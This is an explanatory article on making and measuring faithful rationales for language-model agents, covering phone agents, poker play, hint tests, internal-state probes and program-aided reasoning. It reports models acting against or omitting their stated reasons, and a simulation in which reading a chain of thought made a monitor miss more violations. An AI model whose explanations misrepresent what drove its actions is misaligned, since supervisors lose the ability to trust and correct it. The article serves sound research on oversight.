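# Training language models to give explanations tied to executable actions

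## What it means to tie an explanation to an action

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers now connect such models to phones, code repositories, robots and cars, where the output taps a button, runs a command or turns a wheel. Many of these systems also write a sentence or two explaining each step. A supervisor may read these explanations to decide whether the system should continue, and an engineer may read them to find out why it failed. Both assume that the explanations are true, but ordinary training does little to make them so. Researchers have tried to make the explanations more reliable by linking the stated reason to something that a program can check.

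At each step the model receives an input $x$, such as a user's instruction and a screenshot, and outputs a rationale $z$ and an executable action $a$. The rationale is text in which the model gives its reasons. The action is what a machine then carries out, such as a tap, a tool call or a line of code. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes phone agents as models that produce reasoning and an action together from an instruction, a screenshot and sometimes a history of earlier steps.

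A rationale $z$ can influence the action $a$ only if the model generates the rationale first. The probability of the whole output given the input $x$ then factors as $P(z, a \mid x) = P(z \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, z)$. Researchers usually call a rationale in this position a chain of thought. The model conditions on it when picking the action, but the rationale may or may not change which action the model picks.

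### Three tests of a rationale

Suppose a user asks a phone agent to delete the draft to Ana. The screen lists a draft to Ben in the first row and one to Ana in the second. The agent writes "the draft to Ana is in the second row" but taps the first row, which deletes Ben's draft.

The rationale is grounded, because the facts in it are true of the input, but it is not consistent with the action. Consistency requires that the action be the one the rationale states or implies. Dong and colleagues write $f(z)$ for the action that a reader would infer from the rationale. In this notation, consistency means $f(z) = a$. Here $f(z)$ is a tap on row two and $a$ is a tap on row one. In practice the reader also needs the screenshot, since a phrase like "the button below" doesn't identify a button without it.

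The remaining test is dependence, which requires that changing the rationale, or the factor it names, changes the action in the way the rationale implies. The example so far doesn't show whether the agent's action depends on its rationale. Suppose the agent numbers rows from zero and the phone numbers them from one. If an experimenter changes the rationale to read "third row", the tap moves down a row, as the edit implies, but still lands one row short. The agent acts on its rationale but mistranslates the row number, so it fails only the consistency test.

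Small changes to the story isolate the other two failures. In one, Ana's draft is in the first row, but the agent misreads the screen, writes "second row" and taps the second row. The action matches the text and would change to match if the text were edited, but the text is false. In the other, the original screen is restored, and the agent writes "second row" and taps the second row because it taps the second row of every list. The text is correct and the action matches it, but the stated reason did not influence the action.

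| Row of Ana's draft | Row in the rationale | Row the agent taps | Tap after an edit to "third row" | Only test that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | moves to 2 | consistency |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | moves to 3 | groundedness |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | stays on 2 | dependence |

A rationale that fails any of the tests is unsupported, even if the action succeeds. The agent that always taps row two deletes the right draft as long as Ana's draft is in that row, so counting successes will not reveal the problem until her draft appears in a different row.

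Dependence also has two versions, because an action can depend on the rationale's text or on the factor the text names. An agent that reads the screen directly and ignores its own text shows only the second. Rewriting its rationale doesn't change where it taps, but moving Ana's draft does, so the rationale names the right factor even though its text had no effect. When the rationale comes after the action, only dependence on the factor makes sense. An experiment on dependence therefore has to specify whether the experimenter changed the text or the factor.

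Papers often call all of this faithfulness. In the strict sense, a faithful rationale reflects what determined the action, which nobody can observe directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on proxies instead, each with its own assumptions. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that tests based only on a model's outputs measure self-consistency and should not be called tests of faithfulness. That objection applies to all three tests above. The dependence test comes closest to the strict sense because it involves an intervention, but it too measures only the model's behaviour.

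The failures occur separately in real systems. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) has a category for conclusions that rest on information absent from the input, which is a groundedness failure. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a taxonomy of agent failures, separates errors in an agent's reasoning from actions that contradict that reasoning.

Explanations are easier to check in poker because a program can estimate how good a hand is. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em and write their decision on a labelled line before each move. The move contradicted the written decision in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In a further run, Haiku also had to write its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed for a call to break even (the pot odds), and the rule it was applying.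 Wang judged its errors against a simple reference rule and could classify 653 of them. In 37.8% of these, the estimated chance of winning was more than 0.15 away from a simulated value. In another 33.4%, the inputs were sound but the model broke its own rule. In one such case, it put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, wrote that it should raise whenever its chance exceeded the pot odds by more than 0.05, and then decided to call.

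That hand shows why consistency is hard to define. The move matches the decision written at the end of the rationale but contradicts what the numbers and the rule imply, so a check that compares the move with only the last line will pass it.

Testing whether an action depends on the reasoning takes a different kind of experiment. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-oss-20b in a small text maze with walls, a key and a locked door. When they transplanted the opening of the reasoning from one decision into another and forced a choice, the choice followed the transplanted text. So the action depends on at least part of the reasoning. The preferred move typically settled about halfway through, and much of the later text came after the decision. They also give three cases, close to the phone example, in which the model correctly reported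 that a direction was blocked but walked into the wall anyway. The model gave those reports in answer to separate questions, so they are not strictly part of its rationale.

### Why a fluent reason need not be a true one

A convincing explanation can have no connection with the decision it explains. The clearest demonstration, *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017), predates today's language models. It describes a system that explains moves in Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. Twelve people thought aloud while playing, producing 225 pairs of a move and a reason. The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar that generates similar sentences for any situation. They then trained a neural network to produce such a sentence from the move and the states before and after it, although a player choosing a move can't yet see its result. The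 network produced the right kind of sentence in 69% to 80% of test cases, depending on the map, compared with about 20% or less for always choosing the most common kind.

Ehsan and colleagues then showed 53 people three robots that behaved identically. One gave the generated reasons, one only announced its moves, and one displayed numbers. People ranked the robot that gave reasons highest, and one participant felt able to "get into" its mind. Since the robots behaved the same way, the ranking could only reflect how they communicated.

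In the follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected over 2,000 explanations from 60 players and trained two versions of the generator. One saw a window of seven by seven squares around the frog, which is about what a game-playing agent needs, and the other saw the whole board. For the same step to the right, the first version mentioned cars to the left and in front, and the second mentioned being "more centered". A group of 128 people rated the generated reasons well above randomly chosen ones for confidence, human-likeness, justification and understandability. In a separate study with 65 people, 48 had more confidence in the whole-board version and 15 preferred the other. But human players made the moves in these videos, so neither version was explaining a decision made by a machine.

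In their 2019 paper, the researchers define a rationale as a justification based on how a human would think, and they warn that such rationales do not literally expose the workings of the system. They wanted rapport and speed, which are defensible aims for a companion robot. But such a rationale is close to useless for someone who has to decide whether to trust the system's next action.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Their example is a text generator trained on human explanations, whose output is plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. They argue that human ratings cannot guarantee faithfulness either, because a person who could recognise the model's true reasoning would not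 need the explanation.

An improvement in users' performance doesn't show that an explanation represents the model accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with the tool because they could recognize wrong answers by the highlighted punctuation, but every highlight would still misrepresent the model.

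The argument against human judgement seems right for dependence but too strong for the other two tests. Anyone can look at the screen and see which row holds Ana's draft and which row the agent tapped.

Language models may face the same pressure as the Frogger generator. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) conjectures that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer, could work against faithful self-explanation. The Frogger ratings do show that people will prefer a reason without any evidence that it is the real one.

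### What training rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's training on example outputs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes SFT as teaching the model to imitate a fixed demonstration by raising the probability of each successive piece of the text. If the demonstration contains a rationale and an action, the model learns to produce both, but the training objective does not compare them.

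Reinforcement learning works on the model's own attempts. The model samples an output, a reward function scores it, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same input, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and assigns output $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

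A positive advantage makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Earlier methods had to train a second model to estimate the expected reward, but here the group's average takes its place. If the phone agent makes four attempts and only one deletes the right draft, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation about 0.43. The success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. When all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward, as *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) points out.

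In the basic version, every word of an output receives the same advantage, so when a false rationale is followed by a tap that happens to be correct, the update reinforces both.

The reward often comes from a verifier, a program that computes whether a claim is true. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) defines it as a function that returns 1 if an output solves the query and 0 if it does not. Proof checkers and code tests both fit this definition. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek checked mathematical answers by rule and ran code against test cases. Trained with GRPO on these rewards, its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The reward depended only on the final answer and the output's format, and the researchers deliberately left the content of the reasoning unconstrained. A verifier that checks only which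 draft disappeared would likewise give full marks to the agent that always taps row two.

### Four things a program can check

A check supports the rationale only if it tests the rationale itself. The most direct way to do this is to write the explanation as a program and run it. The phone agent would write code that searches the list for "Ana" and taps the row it finds, instead of a sentence about the second row. Running the code produces the action, so the action is consistent with the explanation and depends on the code. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* describes an early proposal of this kind by Lyu and colleagues (2023), but calls the result only superficially faithful. In that proposal, the model converts its explanation into symbolic steps and a deterministic solver derives the answer, but the solver reflects human ideas of what is plausible. Code also runs just as well on a false premise,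 and running it does not reveal why the model wrote it.

A developer can also leave the explanation in ordinary language and check its claims. For the draft to Ana, a program looks up the row in the app's list. This catches false factual claims but doesn't affect which row the agent taps.

To check whether an explanation matches an action, a program infers $f(z)$ from the rationale and compares it with the action $a$. Some training methods use the match as a consistency reward. This check would have flagged the tap that deleted Ben's draft. But the agent that taps row two of every list could pass it by writing "second row" every time.

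Finally, an explanation can be tested by its predictions. If the agent taps a row because Ana's name is on it, then moving her draft to the third row should move the tap there, and running the model again on the altered screen will show whether it does. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a related test, in which the experimenter erases the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and expects the decision to change. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark named ERASER that does the reverse, making a model predict again from the cited passages alone. Other related experiments add a hint to a question and check whether a reasoning model's text mentions it.

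Of these checks, only testing predictions examines the factor behind the action, and it requires at least one extra run per prediction. It can refute a rationale more easily than confirm it, because one tap on the wrong row is enough to discredit the rationale, while a correct tap doesn't show that it holds on untried screens. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation method will pass on all inputs, and they recommend measuring how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict.

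## How a mismatch between explanation and action is measured

Published figures for how often agents contradict their own rationales differ widely. Much of this variation comes from how researchers decide which action a rationale implies.

### The implied action and the executed action

Dong and colleagues compare the implied action $f(z)$ and the executed action $a$ with a reference action $a^*$, which is labeled as correct for each step in a benchmark. A second model infers $f(z)$ from the rationale, the screenshot and any history. Exact match is 1 when $a = a^*$, and ground-truth alignment is 1 when $f(z) = a^*$. Both scores require the right type of action and the right parameters, such as where to tap.

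In an execution gap, the rationale implies the right action but the agent carries out a wrong one. In a reasoning gap, the agent carries out the right action but the rationale implies a different one. As shares of $N$ steps,

$$\mathrm{EG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(z_n) = a_n^* \text{ and } a_n \neq a_n^*], \qquad \mathrm{RG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(z_n) \neq a_n^* \text{ and } a_n = a_n^*]$$

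The agent that wrote "second row" and deleted Ben's draft from the first row would count towards the execution gap.

Dong and colleagues tested six models from three families of open-source phone agents on three benchmarks. The execution gap ranged from 2.28% to 21.75% of steps and the reasoning gap from 2.06% to 10.57%. The execution gap was larger in 14 of the 18 model-benchmark pairs. Dong and colleagues attribute the exceptions to shortcuts learned during supervised fine-tuning, where an agent chooses actions directly from the screen and ignores its own text. That is plausible, but neither gap measures whether an agent's actions depend on its text.

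Their finding on model size is less certain. They report that both gaps shrink as one family, UI-TARS, grows from 2 to 72 billion parameters, and that the largest models still have execution gaps above 10%. But in their results table, two 7-billion-parameter versions have gaps of about 9.2% on the same benchmark, which is inconsistent with gaps shrinking as models grow.

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps with these results:

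| Rationale implies the right action | Executed action is right | Steps | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 60 | both right |
| yes | no | 15 | execution gap |
| no | yes | 10 | reasoning gap |
| no | no | 15 | both wrong |

Exact match is 70% and ground-truth alignment is 75%. In the 25 steps that make up the two gaps, the implied and executed actions must differ, because only one of them equals the reference. The 15 steps with both wrong are ambiguous. The agent may have written "third row" and tapped either the third row or the fifth, and both cases score zero on both metrics. The true share of mismatched steps is between 25% and 40%, and only a direct comparison of $f(z)$ with $a$ can narrow that range.

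The same uncertainty affects the real results. For GUI-Owl-7B on CAGUI, a benchmark of Chinese apps, the two gaps add up to 24.6% of steps. Both the rationale and the action were wrong in another 17.3%, so the mismatch could be as high as 41.9% if they also disagreed with each other in all of those steps. Similar averages can also hide mismatches. On the AndroidControl benchmark, UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 76.10% on exact match and 76.22% on ground-truth alignment, but its gaps were 5.53% and 5.41%, so at least one step in ten was mismatched.

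Relying on a reference action causes a further problem, because offline tests like these assume the agent stays on the recorded path (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*). In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, an agent looking for the best-rated lamp on a shopping site decided to close a pop-up first, and its tap landed far from the recorded one. The step counts as wrong on both scores, although closing the pop-up may have been sensible and the tap may have matched the plan.

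The paper's example of a reasoning gap is also debatable. The agent wrote that it would click the back button in the top left corner, then pressed the phone's own back key, which was the reference action. Strict matching counts these as different actions, but most supervisors would not call the rationale misleading.

*PACT* (2026), a training method for phone agents, uses a program to extract a plan from the rationale. The program then checks the plan against the reference, the action against the reference, and the action against the plan. The last check tests consistency directly and needs no reference. None of the three checks tests groundedness, since a rationale can misdescribe the screen and still imply the right tap.

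The second model that computes $f(z)$ also makes mistakes. Dong and colleagues used AgentCPM-GUI-8B, which is also one of the six agents under test. Its outputs matched human labels in 77% to 94% of cases, depending on the agent and benchmark, and agreement was lowest for its own rationales. These error rates of 6% to 23% are large relative to the gaps of 2% to 22%.

The second model's errors also distort the two gaps unequally. Suppose it misjudges 10% of rationales in each row of the 100-step example. Six of the 60 steps where both rationale and action are right are then miscounted as reasoning gaps, while only one of the 10 real reasoning gaps is missed, so the measured reasoning gap rises from 10 to 15. The execution gap stays at 15 because it gains as many steps as it loses. A small measured reasoning gap is therefore weak evidence that an agent ever takes the right action for the wrong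 reason.

### The hint test

Both gaps concern what the rationale implies. But a rationale can imply the action that follows and still omit the factor that led to it. The hint test checks for such omissions by introducing a factor whose influence the experimenter can observe.

In Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, the procedure starts with a multiple-choice question and no hint. The model then gets the same question with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option. One hint attributes the answer to a Stanford professor, and another places it in a tag that looks like the question's metadata. If the answer changes to the hinted option, the hint counts as having influenced the model. A classifier then decides whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint, and the score is

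$$\text{acknowledgment rate} = \frac{\text{influenced cases in which the text acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced cases}}$$

The hint test reverses the dependence test. The experimenter uses a known factor to change the model's answer, then checks whether the rationale mentions it. The hint test uses answers to exam questions instead of executable actions, but the same method would work on a phone if the experimenter planted a banner recommending one of the rows.

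The best-known results come from Anthropic. According to the magazine Exame (2026), its researchers found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in an average of 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such hints significantly more often than non-reasoning models.

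Young applied the test to 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions under six kinds of hint, and the hints changed 10,276 answers in the five categories that a text classifier could assess. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the models acknowledged the hints. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the models released between late 2025 and early 2026, MiniMax-M2.5 scored 73.1% and Qwen3.5-27B 68.3%. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as stolen answer keys, but only 35.5% of hints presented as their own answers from an earlier conversation.

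DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly double Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a different standard for what counts as acknowledgment all contributed. The newer results are therefore not reliable evidence of progress since 2025.

The acknowledgment rate also depends on which text the experimenter checks. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the difference as suppression, though a short answer to an exam question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

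#### Omitting a hint without being unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025; presented at ACL in July 2026) argues that a chain of thought isn't proven unfaithful just because it doesn't mention a hint the model was given. A short text cannot list everything that influenced a large computation. A hint may change which facts the model considers and how it weighs them, and the resulting steps can lead to the answer without mentioning the hint.

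The study first reproduced the pessimistic result. Three small models, given three kinds of hint on three sets of questions, failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it influenced their answer. The study then applied other tests to those cases, such as replacing the reasoning text with dots or making the model unlearn a single reasoning step. For some models, more than half of the chains of thought that had failed the hint test passed one of the other tests.

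Another experiment asked whether more attempts would bring the hint out. If $n$ sampled responses to a question switch to the hinted answer and $c$ of them name the hint, the chance that $k$ of them include at least one that names it is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over questions. Under the professor hint, gemma-3-4b-it reached nearly 0.9 with 16 attempts, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. The curves hardly rose for hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava take the rising curve as a sign of incomplete reporting.

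However, a model can score highly on this measure while rarely naming the hint. If every question had the same rate, a model that named the hint in only 13% of its responses would also reach about 0.9 with 16 attempts, but a supervisor normally reads only one rationale. The paper acknowledges the concern about cherry-picking and replies that chance alone would make all the curves rise in a similar way. But a rate close to zero also gives an almost flat curve, so this reply doesn't resolve the concern.

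Their causal mediation analysis is more convincing. It separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from the effect that passes through the text. Let $p_h(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given question $x$ and chain of thought $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the versions with the hint. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)], \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)]$$

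Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 0.10. Adding the hint but keeping the old text raises it to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Keeping the plain question but inserting the new text raises it to 0.35, an indirect effect of 0.25. For the three small models, the indirect effect of the professor hint was reliably different from zero on every set of questions, even when the text never mentioned the hint. So the text influenced the answer and didn't just justify it afterwards.

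The objection is right that an omitted hint doesn't prove unfaithfulness. The answer can depend on the explanation even if the explanation omits the source of its conclusion. But someone who has to approve the action still doesn't learn that a planted hint changed it. Zaman and Srivastava themselves accept the hint test as a useful measure of what a model reports.

### Measures that read internal states

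All the measures so far rely on text and behaviour. Okcu and colleagues also looked inside gpt-oss-20b as it moved through their maze, to check whether its actions fitted the information available to it. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict a fact from the model's internal activations, to estimate the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. They combined these estimates into a belief $\hat q(s)$, which assigns a probability to each possible state $s$ of the maze. They then worked backwards from the agent's choices to estimate a value $g$ for each state.

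Let $T(s, a')$ be the state that follows if the agent takes action $a'$ in state $s$. For an agent that takes action $a$, the belief-action gap is

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}[g(T(s, a'))] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}[g(T(s, a))]$$

The gap is the expected value the agent gives up by not taking the best action under its estimated belief. Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that moving up is worth 1 and moving left is worth 0, and a 20% chance of the reverse. Moving up then has an expected value of 0.8 and moving left 0.2, so an agent that moves left has a gap of 0.6.

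A separate quantity, $I$, measures what the agent would gain by knowing its state for certain before choosing. In the example it is 0.2, because a fully informed agent would always get 1 instead of an expected 0.8. For each of 3,194 decisions, Okcu and colleagues calculated both quantities before and after the model reasoned. To get the values before reasoning, they forced the model to choose straight from the prompt.

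| Mean over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap $R$ | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state $I$ | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss $R + I$ | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After reasoning, the model's actions fitted its estimated beliefs better, although those beliefs became less certain. The gap also fell from 0.316 to 0.199 on states held out of the probes' training data.

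Two features of the method make the size of the fall uncertain. First, the probe's top choice for the agent's position was correct in only 34.8% of held-out cases before reasoning and 13.1% after it. Second, the researchers fitted the value estimates to the agent's own actions, so a better fit would itself tend to make the actions look more consistent. The estimates predicted 29.2% of held-out actions before reasoning, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four moves, and 45.2% after it.

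The belief-action gap is measured without the rationale, so it doesn't directly serve any of the three tests. It can show that an agent acted against information it probably had, but not whether its explanation was honest about that information. A probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. The researchers could read how decided the model was from its activations, but editing those activations rarely steered its action.

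### Parsers, model judges and human raters

Any measure that uses the rationale requires a person or a program to read it. A rule-based parser takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time, but it easily misreads free text. Wang compared two parsers on the poker players' reasoning. One searched for phrases such as "best to call" and flagged 26.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's moves and 22.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's as contradicting the stated decision. The other read the labelled decision line and flagged under 2% for both. The phrase parser frequently picked the wrong move because players often mention several before choosing one. It could also extract a decision from only 51% of Haiku's responses, compared with 95% for the label parser.

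PACT scores a step only when the rationale states an unambiguous plan. Its parser searches the last four sentences for an explicit plan and rejects negated plans, conflicting actions and plans with several steps. For a tap, the text must contain one explicit coordinate, so "the draft to Ana is in the second row" gets no score. This avoids false alarms, but the resulting consistency rate covers only agents and steps with unusually precise rationales.

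A looser parser can miss real mismatches. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) uses keywords to check whether the rationale and the executed action match in type and in details such as the text to type or the direction of a swipe. This check catches an agent that writes "type" and then clicks, but it could easily miss a tap on the wrong row, because the rationale and the action both involve a tap.

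Model judges can read vaguer text, and they are cheap. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) paid $48.99 for Claude Sonnet 4 to judge all 10,276 influenced cases from the hint test, or about half a cent each. He compared Sonnet with a set of 38 text patterns and with a pipeline that passed any case without a pattern match to a panel of three other models. On the same data, the acknowledgment rate was 74.4% with the patterns, 82.6% with the pipeline and 69.7% with Sonnet.

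The choice of classifier changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as acknowledgment. The patterns accept any mention of the professor, while Sonnet was instructed to accept only text that presents the hint as a reason for the answer. Under the professor hint, the pipeline accepted 883 cases that Sonnet rejected, and Sonnet accepted only two that the pipeline rejected.

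Raw agreement can also make two classifiers seem more consistent than they are, so Young reports Cohen's kappa, $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$. Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each classifier gives a positive label. For the professor hint, the pipeline and Sonnet agreed in 56.5% of cases. But the pipeline labeled 97.3% of cases positive and Sonnet labeled 53.9% positive, so chance alone would produce about 53.7% agreement, and kappa is only 0.06.

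Rare events cause a similar problem. The judge that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect named hints agreed with their own labels in 80% of cases, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These figures fit a sample in which about 16% of texts named the hint, so a judge that labeled every text "not named" would have agreed with their labels in 84% of cases. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their comparisons on texts with no hint words and reached the same conclusions, so this weakness probably doesn't undermine their objection.

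The text a judge reads can also mislead it. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra for violations. The monitor missed 19% of the violating runs when it received only the record of actions, and 51% when it also received the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of runs or explain the result, and other experiments have found that reading the reasoning helps a monitor. The result is still a reason for caution when a model judges a rationale and an action together, because a plausible rationale may make a bad action look acceptable. PACT's parser avoids this risk by extracting the plan before it reads the action.

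Human raters are the usual standard for checking both parsers and judges, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. Dong and colleagues had two experts label each of 1,800 sampled steps and kept only those where both gave the same definite answer. That left 1,431 steps, with about a fifth discarded as unclear or disputed. They therefore measured their second model's accuracy only on the easier cases. The experts also saw the correct tap highlighted on the screen, which may have made vague rationales seem to point to it.

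Even a small set of human labels can show which way a judge errs. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) compared a Qwen3-32B judge with human labels of whether an answer matched its reasoning. The judge erred towards reporting inconsistency, so the paper's consistency rates are, if anything, slightly too low. Young had no human labels for his 10,276 cases and doesn't claim that any of his classifiers is correct. He recommends reporting the range across several classifiers instead of a single number.

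## Explanations written as programs and run

The consistency measures described so far all rely on a reader or a parser to work out which action the prose implies. If the model writes its reasoning as code, running the code produces the action directly, so $a = f(z)$ automatically.

Suppose a shop asks a model what to charge for an $80 order, and the model writes this in Python:

```python
# Members get 15% off, and this customer is a member.
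price = 80
total = price * 0.85
```

The interpreter ignores the first line because the # marks it as a comment. The run confirms that the total, 80 × 0.85, is 68, but it gives no evidence that this customer is a member or that members get 15% off. A program that runs can still contain an unsupported reason. The model may build a false premise into the program when translating the question, or write a comment that doesn't describe the code.

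### Leaving the solving to an interpreter

Language models in 2022 often set up a word problem correctly and then got the arithmetic wrong. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) therefore had the model write only the set-up. Their prompt contained a few example questions, each with a program that solves it but without the final answer. The model wrote a similar program for each new question, and Python ran it to produce the answer.

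To test the method on harder arithmetic, they replaced one number in each question of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a random integer of up to seven digits. The program method still solved 61.2% of the questions, while ordinary chain of thought solved 23.1%. In 16 of 25 cases they examined, the chain of thought was nearly the same with large numbers as with small ones, so the usual problem was calculation, not reasoning.

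That work aimed mainly at accuracy, whereas Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, wanted an explanation that actually produces the answer. In their example, John sells some of his 13 Lego sets at $15 each, buys eight games at $20 each and has $5 left. The question is how many sets he still has, and the correct answer is 2. A model's chain of thought had him selling all 13 and ending up with $200, and then gave the answer as 0. Lyu and colleagues argue that this answer doesn't follow from the reasoning, though a charitable reader could reply that someone who sells all his sets has none left. If the reasoning were written as a program, there would be no such dispute, because running it would give only one result.

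The method has two stages. In the translation stage, the model turns the question into a chain of comments and code. The comments divide the question into smaller ones, note which depend on others and quote the supporting words from the question. In the problem-solving stage, a Python interpreter, logic engine or planner runs the code. These solvers are deterministic, so they always give the same output for the same input. For example, when a user asks a kitchen robot to throw away a spilled coke and bring something to clean with, the model writes a goal in which the coke is in the trash and a sponge is with the user. The planner then outputs the robot's actions, starting with finding the coke and picking it up.

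Both papers used OpenAI's Codex model for the main comparisons:

| Source | Benchmark | Chain of thought | Program and solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GSM8K | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| Gao and colleagues | GSM8K with large numbers | 23.1% | 61.2% |
| Lyu and colleagues | GSM8K | 63.3% | 72.3% |
| Lyu and colleagues | CLUTRR (family relations) | 48.5% | 58.9% |
| Lyu and colleagues | SayCan (kitchen robot) | 86.4% | 89.3% |
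| Lyu and colleagues | StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 72.5% | 63.0% |

StrategyQA is the exception. Lyu and colleagues think the main cause is probably that Codex's training data contained little Datalog, the logic language it had to use for this task. Syntax problems accounted for 29% of the cases that chain of thought got right and the program method got wrong. Another possible cause is that many questions depend more on knowing facts than on combining them.

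Lyu and colleagues also removed the solver and had the model state the answer itself after writing its program. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 50.8 points, to about the level of a model that answers without reasoning. The model could write a correct program without being able to work out its result, so the gain came from running the code. On the kitchen tasks, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without the solver, perhaps because each action corresponds to one reasoning step, which leaves little to compute.

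### Translating the question into a program

*Logic-LM* (2023), which pairs a language model with solvers for logic problems, guarantees faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Lyu and colleagues don't set this condition because their method is meant to reveal the reasoning behind both right and wrong answers. The two papers differ partly in terminology. If the model translates a problem badly, the resulting program still determines the answer, so it passes the consistency test but may fail the groundedness test.

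Some translations leave very little for the solver to do. In one *PAL* prompt, the task is to count the vegetables in a list that also includes chairs and fridges. The program stores only the vegetables and their quantities, so the model has already classified a potato as a vegetable and excluded the fridge before Python adds up the quantities. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, the question is whether an apple would sink in water. The model writes down the two densities from memory, and the solver only compares them.

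A false premise can even lead to the right answer. When Lyu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge the reasoning behind correct answers, the workers rated it fully correct more than 90% of the time for word problems and kitchen tasks, but only 66.7% of the time for StrategyQA. StrategyQA answers can only be true or false, so many flawed chains reach the right one. The model correctly answered "true" when asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but its reasoning contained the false claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

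*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that small translation errors can severely affect a solver's results and lost information can make a problem unsolvable. As a remedy, it describes having the model translate the question several times and taking the most common answer. Voting should help with occasional slips, but it won't help if the model assumes in every translation that the customer is a member.

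A better fix for the discount is to make the program look up the premise:

```python
price = order["price"]
total = price * 0.85 if customer["is_member"] else price
```

The result now depends on the customer's record. If it lists the customer as a non-member, the total is 80. But the model still chose the 15% rate and the rule for applying it, and the interpreter can't check either against the shop's policy.

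### Comments that do not describe the code

The comment in the first discount program fails the dependence test because the code still gives 68 when the comment is changed to "this customer is not a member". Someone who reads only the comments would get a reason that had no effect on the result.

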